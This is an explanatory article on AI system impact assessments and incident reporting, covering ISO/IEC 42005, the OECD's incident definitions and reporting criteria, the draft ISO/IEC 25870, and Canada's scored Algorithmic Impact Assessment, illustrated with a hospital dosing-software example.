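# AI system impact assessment standards and their relation to incident classification and reporting

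## What an impact assessment and an incident report are

An organisation that builds or uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system can keep two kinds of record about the system's effects on people. An AI system impact assessment describes how the system might affect them, and the organisation usually writes it before putting the system into use. An AI incident report describes an event that went wrong, the system that caused it, and the people it harmed or nearly harmed. Different standards and laws govern the two records, but much of their content is the same: the system, its users, the people it affects and the ways it can harm them.

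### Impact assessment and risk assessment

The international standard on impact assessment is ISO/IEC 42005, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in May 2025. Its British edition, BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), describes an AI system impact assessment as a "formal, documented process" in which an organisation that develops, provides or uses AI considers the impacts on individuals, groups of individuals and societies. An informal, unrecorded conversation among engineers about who might get hurt does not qualify. Neither does a study of what a failure would cost the company, because the assessment concerns impacts on people and societies. It covers benefits as well as harms.

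ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages AI as a whole, defines impact assessment slightly differently. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical adoption of that text, impacts are "identified, evaluated and addressed", whereas in ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) they are only "considered". Read literally, the newer wording would let an organisation consider a harm without addressing it. The difference probably matters little, since ISO/IEC 42005 has a separate part on measures to address harms.

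ISO/IEC 42001 requires both an impact assessment and a risk assessment, and the risk assessment is wider. In it, the organisation works out the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimates how likely they are, compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk, and decides which risks to treat first. The impact assessment covers only the consequences for individuals and societies, including those of foreseeable misuse. The organisation must then take the results of the impact assessment into account in the risk assessment.

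For example, a hospital might plan to use software that recommends drug doses. Its impact assessment might record that a wrong dose could poison a patient or leave one in pain, that children are at greater risk than adults, and that tired staff may stop checking the recommendations. For the risk of poisoning, the risk assessment would add how often such an error is likely to get past the nurse, what a lawsuit would cost the hospital, and whether the hospital can accept the risk that remains.

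ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) warns that international standards define "risk" in significantly different ways. In one family of standards, a risk is any deviation from an organisation's objectives, good or bad; in others, it is only a possible bad outcome. A hospital manager using the first definition could list unexpectedly fast prescribing as a risk, but a safety engineer using the second would not.

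### Incidents, hazards and near misses

For the events themselves, the most developed vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments, and built their definitions on the line between actual and potential harm. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm in at least one of four classes:

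- injury or harm to the health of a person or group, including psychological harm;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes the financial and electoral systems;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

These classes include deliberate misuse of a system, and can include training a model on copyrighted material, even before anyone has deployed it. Perset and Aranda also count a company's financial losses and damaged reputation as harm to property. An event that harms only a company can therefore be an AI incident, even though it would be covered by a risk assessment rather than an impact assessment of the kind described in ISO/IEC 42005.

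The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Perset and Aranda classify a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, as a hazard. The category also includes risks that have not yet produced any event, such as a flaw in a system's design or training. Dosing software that confuses milligrams with micrograms is a hazard from the day the hospital installs it, before it has recommended anything. In these terms, the part of an impact assessment that covers harms is roughly a list of hazards.

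The OECD also grades incidents and hazards by severity. An incident is serious if it causes death or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A hazard is serious if it could plausibly lead to such an outcome. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide where "serious" begins.

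ISO and IEC are drafting a standard, ISO/IEC 25870, on the data that an incident report should contain, and it defines an incident more broadly. Garris, the draft's project editor, presented *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* at a May 2026 workshop and defines an AI incident there as an event associated with an AI system "that results or can result in harm", with a note that this includes near misses. The difference is a little surprising, because the project began when the OECD asked the ISO/IEC committee in spring 2025 to turn the OECD's reporting framework into an international standard, and the drafters mean to stay compatible with that framework. The text was still a working draft at the time of the workshop, with a target date of October 2027, so the definition may change.

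Staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which hosted the workshop, brought their own working definitions. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, call an event an "AI-induced incident" only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. They classify attacks on AI systems separately, as AI cybersecurity incidents, which only have to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its information.

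Suppose the hospital's software recommends ten times the right dose of a strong painkiller. The nurse sees that the dose is wrong and gives the correct one, and the patient never notices. The table shows how the three sets of definitions apply to this event and some variations.

| What happened | Perset and Aranda (OECD) | Garris (draft ISO/IEC 25870) | Raunak and Cihon (NIST) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
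| The nurse catches the wrong dose | AI hazard, and a serious one if the dose could have killed | AI incident | Not an AI-induced incident |
| The nurse misses it and the patient falls ill | AI incident | AI incident | AI-induced incident |
| The nurse misses it and the patient dies | Serious AI incident | AI incident | AI-induced incident |
| An intruder altered the software's drug data, and the nurse catches the wrong dose | AI hazard | AI incident | AI cybersecurity incident |

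The cases in the table are less clear-cut than they look. If the nurse spent two hours checking the dose while the patient lay in pain, the delay could arguably count as a harm to health, which would make the first row an incident under all three. Raunak and Cihon also allow for limiting the harms that count, for example to national security and public safety, and a single patient's illness might then fall outside their category.

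The choice of definition matters most for counting incidents. A hospital whose nurses caught forty wrong doses last year and missed none had forty AI incidents under the ISO/IEC draft and none under the OECD's definition. The forty can still be reported to the OECD because its reporting framework also accepts hazards, but anyone comparing totals from two sources has to know which definition each used.

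Counting only actual harm makes the total a measure of damage and gives staff a fairly clear test for whether an event qualifies. Including near misses lets an organisation learn from events before anyone gets hurt, but it makes the boundary vaguer. Almost any wrong output from dosing software "can" result in harm, and the draft definition has no equivalent of the OECD's "plausibly" to exclude remote possibilities. The disagreement extends beyond drafters. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists inconsistent and unclear definitions of AI incidents as the first of its key discussion points.

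### Classification, reporting and response

Classification means deciding what kind of event took place and how severe it was. It is easily confused with reporting, which means telling someone outside the organisation, and response, which means stopping the harm and repairing its cause. In the hospital, a safety officer classifies the tenfold dose as a near miss that could have killed. The hospital reports it to the software's maker, and perhaps to a regulator. It responds by switching off recommendations for that drug and checking what other patients on the ward received.

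NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides that the Frontier Model Forum presented at the same workshop, distinguishes incident reporting from incident response. The Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes reporting as a formal notification that a company sends to a government authority after the event and within a set period. Response happens in real time and involves the company's own teams and the affected parties. The Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond, and against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. Its members have an interest in the second warning because they would have to meet those deadlines. That warning is still fair, because a hospital that must report within hours may have to classify the event before it knows what went wrong.

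The Forum's idea of reporting is narrower than the OECD's. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) would let anyone file a report, including users and people affected by the system. It gives no guidance on preventive or corrective action after an event.

Defining "incident" does not settle who has to report one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) breaks the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions, including who sends and who receives reports, whether the harm must already have happened, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. The draft ISO/IEC standard leaves most of this open. According to Garris, it does not cover when an organisation should report an incident, who is responsible for reporting it, or who should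 receive the report. The nurse's catch is therefore an AI incident under the draft, but other rules determine whether anyone must report it.

### Guidance, certifiable standards and law

Those other rules come in three kinds, which differ in how binding they are. The first is voluntary guidance, which describes good practice that an organisation can follow as much as it likes. ISO/IEC 42005 is voluntary guidance, and so is ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, which ISO says cannot be used for certification. The OECD's definitions and reporting framework are also voluntary, although governments can build them into their own rules.

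Some standards consist of requirements that an outside auditor can check. ISO/IEC 42001, the main one for AI, requires an organisation to define a process for impact assessment and document the result. Schellman's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) describes how one company, StackAware, assessed its risks and impacts, treated the risks it had found, and then engaged Schellman, an accredited firm, to certify its management system. Certification is normally voluntary, though a customer can make it a condition of a contract. The certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI and does not guarantee that a particular system will not hurt anyone.

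Laws apply whether or not an organisation agrees to them. The EU AI Act and several US state laws require impact assessments, incident reports or both, and each law sets its own thresholds for when these duties apply. The EU uses the term "serious incident", and the OECD drew on an earlier version of the EU's definition, among others, when writing its own.

These instruments also come from different bodies. A joint committee of ISO and IEC writes the AI standards through its subcommittee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, in which national standards bodies take part. At the OECD, staff draft the texts with a group of outside experts, and delegates of the member governments approve them. Legislatures write the laws. The three influence one another. For example, BSI's proposal for the reporting standard, *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, describes the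 work as urgent partly because regulations were starting to make incident reporting compulsory.

### Where the two records meet

An impact assessment can help in writing an incident report. To classify the tenfold dose, the safety officer needs to know what the hospital intended the software to do, which patients it could have harmed, and how badly. A good impact assessment already contains this information. If it also lists an overdose among the foreseeable failures, the officer starts with a harm type and some idea of the severity.

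An incident can also reveal a mistake in the assessment. For example, the hospital may have assumed that a pharmacist would check every dose, when no pharmacist works at night. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), lists changes in a system's performance or operating environment among the reasons to consider a new assessment. An incident may involve no such change, because the software may have had the flaw since it was installed and the hospital has only now learned of it. The draft's list is open-ended, so this new knowledge can count as a reason, but someone has to decide that it does.

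The reporting standard evidently treats impact assessments and incident reports as connected, since Garris describes its framing as based on ISO/IEC 42005, 42001 and 23894, the standard on AI risk management. In a hospital, the compliance office or the supplier may hold the assessment, while the ward keeps the incident report. The safety officer can compare the two only if the hospital has arranged for one person to receive both.

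## ISO/IEC 42005: what the international standard asks organisations to assess

ISO lists ISO/IEC 42005 at 39 pages, and most of the guidance is in two clauses. Clause 5 covers the assessment process, including when to do an assessment and who approves the result. Clause 6 covers what the finished assessment should contain. The five annexes include a taxonomy of harms and benefits and an example template.

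The published edition kept the clause headings of the final draft that ISO circulated in January 2025, though some of the wording under them may have changed. The draft mostly uses "should", which marks a recommendation in ISO documents. CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, the law firm's guide to the published edition, often uses "must" and "required" instead, which is misleading because the standard is voluntary.

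### The process

Under clause 5 of the draft, an organisation should have a structured and consistent way of carrying out assessments, which it can adapt to its circumstances. These include the law, the system's intended use, the organisation's risk appetite (how much risk it is willing to accept) and the competitive landscape. The last two are surprising in a document about effects on other people. The draft allows these circumstances to shape the process but not the findings. However, a hospital trying to keep up with its rivals could choose a less thorough process and find fewer effects as a result.

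The organisation should also document how the AI impact assessment relates to its risk assessment and any other impact assessments. A hospital, for example, will normally have already assessed the privacy of its patient records, and much of that work describes the same data. Annex D has guides for coordinating the AI assessment with assessments of privacy, security, human rights, the environment, finance and business. CMS recommends making one person or team responsible for coordination and keeping all the assessments in a central repository. With a central repository, the safety officer would also know where to look after an incident.

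The organisation decides when to assess a system. It can choose to assess only "high-risk" systems in full, in which case the draft recommends writing down what counts as high-risk and what triggers an assessment. It can use a short version of the assessment to identify these systems. The hospital might give its staff-rota software only the short assessment, but go on to a full assessment of the software that recommends drug doses.

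An assessment can cover a whole system or one component, and the organisation should state its own role, such as model provider or service provider. The draft suggests considering a single assessment for connected AI systems. Suppose the dosing software takes each patient's weight from another AI system that reads handwritten admission forms. If that system misreads 16 kilograms as 76, the dosing software will calculate a dangerous dose even though it is working correctly. Separate assessments could miss this risk because each system might seem acceptable on its own.

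The draft lists tasks to assign, including setting the scope, finding resources, reporting the results and arranging approval. It also names groups who could contribute: research and development, marketing and sales, security and operations, lawyers, and labour representatives. Patients or the general public could be included only as "other relevant interested parties". According to CMS, the published edition is broader and includes consultation with people whom the system affects directly or indirectly, including vulnerable groups.

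The part on thresholds covers sensitive and restricted uses. The draft defines a sensitive use as one that can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies. A restricted use is one that laws, organisational policies or contracts constrain. Recommending doses of strong painkillers is clearly a sensitive use. Recommending them for newborns would also be a restricted use if the supplier's contract ruled that out. According to CMS, an organisation should base its thresholds on legal requirements, stakeholders' expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art, and should document what happens when a use crosses one, such as escalation to senior staff.

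The same part covers impact scales, which use grades such as "moderate" or "severe", and lets each organisation set its own. Two hospitals with the same software could therefore both follow the guidance and still grade the same overdose differently.

The assessment itself follows, then analysis, recording and approval. CMS describes an evaluation of both the magnitude and the likelihood of each impact. Since the wider risk assessment also considers likelihood, the two exercises overlap more than their definitions suggest. The organisation should specify who approves the result and when it needs external validation. Nemko Digital, a certification company, describes approval as the step that ensures an organisation changes or abandons a system with unacceptable risks before deploying it, though this depends on the approver having the power to refuse.

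### The content

Clause 6 first covers the scope of the assessment and the system, then later the people affected. Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2025), an identical adoption of the standard, lists all its parts. The table gives the main ones in order, with entries the hospital might write for its dosing software.

| Part of clause 6 | What the hospital might record |
| --- | --- |
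| Description, capabilities and purpose | Recommends drug doses from a patient's age, weight and test results, to reduce prescribing errors |
| Intended and unintended uses | Designed for adults and older children, not for newborns |
| Data and its quality | Past prescriptions from three hospitals, with few children among the patients |
| Algorithms and models | A model that the supplier trained, with little information on how |
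| Deployment environment | Two sites in one city, screens in English only, no pharmacist at night |
| Interested parties | Patients and nurses; also families, pharmacists and the supplier |
| Benefits and harms | Fewer arithmetic errors; poisoning or untreated pain when a dose is wrong |
| Failures and foreseeable misuse | The software confuses units; tired staff accept doses without checking them |
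| Measures in response | A maximum dose for each drug; a second check for every child |

The entry on models would be the hardest for a hospital to fill in. The clause covers the algorithms an organisation uses, the models in the system, and how both were developed. A buyer knows only as much of this as the supplier is willing to share. The standard is for developers, providers and users, so a supplier could do its own assessment and give the hospital the relevant parts.

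Unintended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse are different categories, although the draft notes that people in consumer safety increasingly treat the terms as synonyms. An unintended use is one that nobody designed the system for. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from the readily predictable behaviour of intended users. The draft includes the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. If a nurse tries the software on a newborn because no pharmacist is there to ask, that use fits both descriptions.

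An intruder altering the drug data does not meet the definition of foreseeable misuse, however predictable the attack, because an intruder is not an intended user. The hospital could still record the result as a system failure or deal with it in a security assessment, and someone should check that it appears in one of them.

The clause separates directly affected interested parties from other relevant ones. An "interested party" is any person or organisation that can affect a decision, be affected by it, or perceive itself to be affected, so the term includes even a patient who wrongly believes that software chose their dose. Directly affected parties are presumably those who experience the effects of what the system does, whether or not they use it. This would include a patient who receives the recommended dose and a nurse whose work the software changes. The patient's family and the supplier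 fit more naturally among the other relevant parties. A father who gives his daughter the recommended dose at home and loses a week's pay when it makes her ill is harder to place, but the hospital should at least list him in one of the two groups.

The clause has eight headings for benefits and harms: accountability, transparency, fairness and discrimination, privacy, reliability, safety, explainability, and environmental impact. Most of these are qualities that a system can have or lack, whereas the OECD's four classes of harm are kinds of damage. An overdose that happens mostly to children could come under safety, reliability and fairness. This makes the assessment thorough, but an officer checking whether the hospital foresaw the overdose may have to read three entries.

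A late edit to the standard narrowed the range of impacts an organisation should consider. The final draft contains both the older heading for this part, "Actual and potential impacts", and its replacement, "Actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts", which the published edition uses. Nearly anything is a potential impact of dosing software, but the new wording excludes remote possibilities, much as "plausibly" does in the OECD's definition of a hazard. It also lets an organisation argue after an incident that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, though that argument gets weaker each time a similar system fails somewhere else.

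### The taxonomy and the template

Annex C is a taxonomy of harms and benefits. CMS describes it as a template for identifying and evaluating possible impacts across objectives such as accountability, fairness, reliability, security and privacy. Without something like it, an assessor tends to record the harms that come to mind first, which for dosing software are overdoses. A fixed list makes the assessor more likely to consider who can see the patients' data as well. Including security is useful because clause 6 has no heading for it under benefits and harms, so an assessor might otherwise overlook intruders.

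Annex E is an example of a complete assessment form, which organisations can adapt. It follows the order of clause 6, from general information about the system to the impact of failures and misuse. In the contents that Standards Australia lists, the form ends there and has no separate heading for measures in response. A hospital that copied only the headings would have no obvious place to record what it had done about the harms it listed. It would be sensible to add that heading, and perhaps another for incidents since the last review.

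*Impact Matters!* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing AI projects, criticises the standard for listing topics to cover without formulating concrete questions. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment does include such questions. They matter most for inexperienced assessors. Under "fairness and discrimination", a hospital manager might write only that the software treats all patients equally. The question "Are its recommendations wrong more often for children than for adults?" is harder to answer without checking.

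### When to reassess

Clause 5.4.2 concerns reassessment triggers, the changes or events after which an organisation should revisit an assessment. In the final draft, an organisation should consider reassessment when there are changes in factors such as:

- the intended use of the system, including who uses it;
- customers' expectations;
- the system itself, including its data, its complexity or type, and its performance;
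- the environment in which it operates;
- the wider context, including laws, contracts, internal policies, interested parties, and the places and sectors in which the organisation works.

The draft's list of triggers does not include incidents, though an organisation can add them. CMS's summary of the triggers in the published edition also omits incidents, but otherwise follows the draft closely.

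They may be missing because the draft seems to be written mainly for changes that an organisation decides on, although a new law or a drop in performance can also be unexpected. The draft recommends that the organisation carry out the new assessment before it implements the change that triggered it. This is possible for a planned change, such as extending the dosing software to the children's ward, but not for an overdose.

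The list as it stands would still cover some incidents. For instance, if the software began to confuse units after an update, that would be a change in its performance. The list is less helpful for a flaw that was there from the start.

Incidents fit more naturally under clause 5.12, on monitoring and review. Nemko Digital says the clause recommends monitoring deployed systems continuously to identify emerging impacts and evaluate whether the measures against harm are working. ISO likewise recommends assessments throughout a system's life, including monitoring after it is on the market, with updates as needed. The tenfold dose that the nurse caught is relevant to both purposes Nemko describes, because it may reveal a failure the hospital had not listed and is evidence that human checking worked on that occasion.

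So an organisation that follows the guidance on monitoring should learn about its own incidents, and can use them to correct its assessment. But the standard seems to have no rule for which events reopen the assessment, so the organisation has to write one itself. The hospital might, for instance, require a review within a week of any near miss that could have killed someone, or of the tenth less serious near miss involving the same drug.

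The same gap appears outside ISO. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that the EU's fundamental rights assessments should not become one-off compliance documents. It recommends tracking errors, discriminatory outcomes, security incidents and complaints while a system is in use, and updating the assessment after a material change in the model, the provider or the context. This also leaves open what to do when incidents accumulate without such a change.

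### Canada's scored questionnaire

ISO/IEC 42005 leaves each organisation to set its own impact scale, but Canada's federal government has set a single scale for its departments. Algorithmic impact assessments are older than the ISO standard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Reisman and colleagues with proposing them in 2018, on the model of environmental assessments. Canada launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019, and all new automated decision systems have had to comply since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The government last amended the directive in June 2025, when it also added more detailed questions to the assessment.

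The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, is a mandatory online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Each answer carries points. The risk questions fall into six areas, with these maximum scores:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
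| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 |

The mitigation questions cover consultations (up to 10 points) and measures to reduce risk (up to 67), for a maximum of 77. The points for mitigation count in an all-or-nothing way. If a project gets at least 80% of them, the department deducts 15% from its raw impact score. If it gets less than 80%, there is no deduction at all. The result is the current score, and its percentage of the maximum determines the impact level:

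| Level | Impact | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little to none | 0% to 25% |
| II | Moderate | 26% to 50% |
| III | High | 51% to 75% |
| IV | Very high | 76% to 100% |

In an invented example, a department wants software to decide which applications for disability benefits need a closer look. The project scores 14 points in the project category, 9 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 6 for the decision, 30 for impact and 22 for data. Its raw impact score is 90 out of 169, or 53%, which is Level III. The department needs at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points to get the 15% deduction, so 61 points would leave the project at Level III. With 62, its current score is 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II.

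The deduction can never lower a project by more than one level, because it removes at most 15 percentage points and the levels are about 25 wide. Near a boundary, though, a single mitigation point can decide the level, as appears to have happened with a pilot project that would use AI to evaluate job candidates. The assessment published by the Government of Canada gave the project a raw score of 33, a mitigation score of 37 and a current score of 28, which put it at Level I. These numbers fit an earlier version of the tool, for which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gave maximums of 126 and 46. On that scale the raw score was 26%, just inside Level II, and the deduction lowered it to 22%. The deduction required at least 36.8 mitigation points, so the project would have been at Level II with one point fewer.

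The deduction did not change the level of an assistant meant to help clear a backlog of pay cases. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, from the federal public works department, lists a raw score of 54 and a current score of 46 after the deduction, and both fall in Level II on the same scale.

Under the directive, some of a project's duties depend on its level. The assessment of the hiring pilot, at Level I, listed no peer review, no notice to the people affected and no Gender-based Analysis Plus (an analysis of how a project affects different groups of people), and the system could make decisions without direct human involvement. Projects at Level II and above must undergo peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (January 2025). Higher levels require more demanding types of review and more human involvement. *Data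 Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a four-level scheme, evidently Canada's, in which the duties at Level IV include peer review, publication and a human in the loop. Duties that apply at every level include testing and monitoring outcomes, consulting lawyers before development, and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

Only a new assessment with updated information can lower a project's level; carrying out these duties does not. A department therefore cannot promise a peer review and then treat the project as less risky.

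A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. It must then review the assessment on a schedule it chooses, and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV and for those that affect many people. Incidents are not a named trigger here either. However, scheduled reviews mean that a flaw present from the start will eventually come up for review even if the system does not change. The Secretariat says departments can base the schedule on the results of monitoring.

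A fixed scale makes projects comparable, but it builds in the judgements behind the points. Questions about data can add more points in total than questions about impact. A project with the worst possible answer to every impact question, and no points anywhere else, would score 31% and be placed in Level II. No real project would look like that, but a system that does serious harm using simple, non-sensitive data could rank below one that does less harm using a lot of personal information.

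The instructions for missing information are more worrying, because a department that does not know the answer to a question is supposed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is suitably strict for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for safeguards it cannot confirm. But it is lenient for risk questions, where a department that has not found out whether its system harms a particular group gets a lower score than one that has found that it does. An incident would sometimes supply the missing answer, and the next assessment could then put the same system at a higher level.

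### Objections to voluntary self-assessment

ISO/IEC 42005 is open to criticism because it is only guidance, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that organisations cannot be certified against it. A hospital can therefore say it follows the standard without confirmation from an accredited auditor, and its claim might rest on a hastily completed template.

Defenders reply that something other than the standard can compel organisations to do an assessment. CMS presents the standard as a practical tool for complying with new laws, meeting clients' demands and showing regulators that a company has been diligent. A company that already has to assess its system may well do it better with a good outline. This argument is weaker for organisations with no such duty. They have only the benefits that ISO lists, such as greater trust and better internal decisions, which may not persuade a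 company whose assessment is likely to be embarrassing.

Self-assessment is a more serious problem, in part because it remains even when the assessment is compulsory. A hospital that has already paid for dosing software decides which uses are sensitive, how severe an overdose is and who signs the approval, and it has a reason to be lenient at each step. But the hospital also knows its wards better than an outsider does, and an impact scale that suits drug doses would be of little use to a company that recommends films. techUK, a British technology trade association, emphasises that the standard gives organisations common global guidelines for evaluating effects on society and individuals. It goes too far when it adds that this ensures the outputs of deployed systems are safe, because a hospital can describe a danger accurately and still approve the software.

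Canada's approach deals with part of this problem. Departments cannot invent their own scale, and most projects of any consequence get a peer review. But departments still answer the questions themselves, and their answers decide whether a peer review takes place. If the hiring pilot was one mitigation point from Level II, then the department's own account of its safeguards was enough to exempt those safeguards from an outside check. In the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, a 2024 study of how the Canadian process has evolved, the official in charge said that the quality of assessments had improved but still varied.

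ISO/IEC 42005 does not require organisations to publish their assessments, although publication would let outsiders do some of the checking. The draft recommends making documentation of the process available to interested parties "where appropriate", and CMS describes reporting inside and outside the organisation with protection for sensitive information. Canadian departments must publish their final results on the government's open data portal, in English and French, so anyone can recalculate the hiring pilot's score. The government has also used the published assessments, with other records, to compile a public register of its AI systems.

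There are good reasons to remove some passages from an assessment before releasing it, but they do not justify withholding the whole document from the patients it describes. A list of the ways dosing software can fail would help someone who wanted to make it fail, and staff may write more frankly if they do not expect their words to be published. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that regulators, worker representatives and affected communities need enough information to test whether safeguards work in practice. After an overdose, an injured patient would want to know whether the hospital had foreseen it, and under the ISO standard the hospital could decline to tell them. Even specialists have not agreed on what the public should get. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) found no consensus on what impact assessments should contain or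 how to report them, though the ISO standard has since offered an answer on content.

Finally, ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for the standard, and Standards Australia sells a single licence to its identical edition for 213.50 Australian dollars. The usual justification is that sales help fund the writing of standards. A hospital can easily afford the price, but a patients' group that wants to compare the hospital's assessment with the standard has to pay the same amount, if it can obtain the assessment at all. Canada's questionnaire is free, and its open licence allows anyone to reuse it.

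## The OECD reporting framework and the draft standard ISO/IEC 25870

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42005 describes how its AI system might affect people, but the standard's template has no place to record the effects the system later had. The OECD published a form for that purpose in 2025. It has 29 questions, which the OECD calls criteria, and anyone who knows of an AI incident or hazard can answer them, including an injured patient. ISO and IEC are now turning the form into an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870.

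### How 88 candidates became 29 criteria

Perset and colleagues took their candidates from four sources. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which finds incidents in the news, both collect events. The third source, the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, describes systems whether or not anything has gone wrong with them. The fourth is the OECD's portal of product recalls from 47 jurisdictions. A recall notice, much like an incident report, has to identify a product, explain the danger and list the possible injuries.

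The OECD drew 88 candidate criteria from the four sources and sorted them into eight groups, or "dimensions". It kept 29 of them. Ten are "recurrent" criteria, which at least three of the four sources used. The other 19 are "complementary" criteria, which add something important that the recurrent ones missed.

| Dimension | What it covers | Candidates | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident metadata | Title, description, date, country, who is reporting | 14 | 9 |
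| Harm details | Type, severity and amount of harm | 17 | 4 |
| People and planet | Who was affected, and which rights or principles | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | Industry, business function, breadth of deployment | 11 | 4 |
| Data and input | The system's training data | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | The model, its usage rights, interaction with other systems | 15 | 3 |
| Task and output | What the system does and how autonomously | 5 | 2 |
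| Other information | Action taken, steps to reproduce the event | 6 | 3 |

Technical detail was cut the most, with only four of the 25 candidates about data and models remaining. This suits reporters outside the company, who would rarely know how a model was trained, but it gives investigators little technical information. Perset and colleagues accept that some places may want further guidelines for getting information about causes from people with privileged access to a system.

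Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system is related to the incident;
- information about the person or organisation submitting the report;
- supporting material, such as links or documents;
- the severity;
- the type of harm.

The mandatory criteria are not simply the most common ones, since the country and the affected groups are recurrent but optional, and the submitter's details are mandatory despite being complementary.

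More surprisingly, the date, the name of the system and the organisation behind it are all optional. A report could therefore be complete without identifying the dosing software, the hospital or the day of the overdose. The description will often include these details, but free text is harder to search, and an authority may struggle to tell whether two reports concern the same event. The OECD lets anyone who builds a reporting system on the framework make more criteria mandatory, and these three seem the obvious ones to add.

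However, some of the mandatory criteria may be too demanding for a form open to everyone. A patient whose nurse told them about a wrong dose may have no document to upload. The submitter's details include an email address, which could discourage a nurse who fears the hospital's management.

Many of the criteria have a fixed set of possible answers so that authorities in different countries can combine their counts of reports. The autonomy criterion, for example, has four levels, from a system that only supports a human to one that acts with no human in the loop. The dosing software would be at the lowest level if a nurse has to give every dose.

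### Severity, harm and the system's part in the event

The severity scale has five values (hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster) and an "other" option. It combines whether anyone was harmed with how bad the harm was or could have been. If software produces a lethal dose and a nurse catches it, that is a serious hazard. If a patient feels sick for an hour after a slightly wrong dose, that is an incident. The incident ranks higher, although the lethal dose is the better reason to switch off the software. Anyone ranking reports by severity should probably rank hazards and incidents separately.

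The form also lets a reporter choose several severity levels for one event. This is odd for a scale, though it could be useful if the same fault injured one patient and endangered ten others.

The harm types are physical, psychological, reputational, economic or property, environmental, public interest or critical infrastructure, and human or fundamental rights, again with an "other" option. This list is more detailed than the OECD's definition of an incident, which has four classes of harm and groups physical and psychological harm together. Since the harm type is mandatory for hazards too, someone reporting a near miss has to choose a harm that did not happen. A count of reports of physical harm will therefore include cases in which no one was physically hurt, unless the person counting also checks the severity. An optional criterion covers the amount of harm, such as deaths, injuries,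 financial losses or the number of people affected.

The OECD offers six options for describing how the system relates to the event, three for direct involvement and three for indirect. The table shows how they apply to the hospital.

| Option | Involvement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct cause | Direct | The software confuses units and recommends ten times the right dose |
| Contributing factor | Direct | The software recommends a slightly high dose, and a faulty pump doubles it |
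| Failure to act | Direct | The software should warn about allergies and misses one |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse | Indirect | A tired nurse accepts a wrong dose without checking it |
| Human error | Indirect | A nurse types in the wrong weight |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | Indirect | The software works as intended but breaks privacy law |

Reporters can choose more than one option, and often should. One of the OECD's examples of overreliance is a physician who accepts an AI tool's wrong treatment suggestion. "Direct cause" also seems to fit, because the tool's output was wrong. If the treatment led to an overdose, the software's supplier might choose only overreliance and the hospital only direct cause, and each could defend its answer.

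The fourth option is also too broad, because it puts a tired nurse's mistake in the same category as someone's use of the software to plan a poisoning. A separate criterion covers whether and how the event involved unintended or wrongful use, but it is optional.

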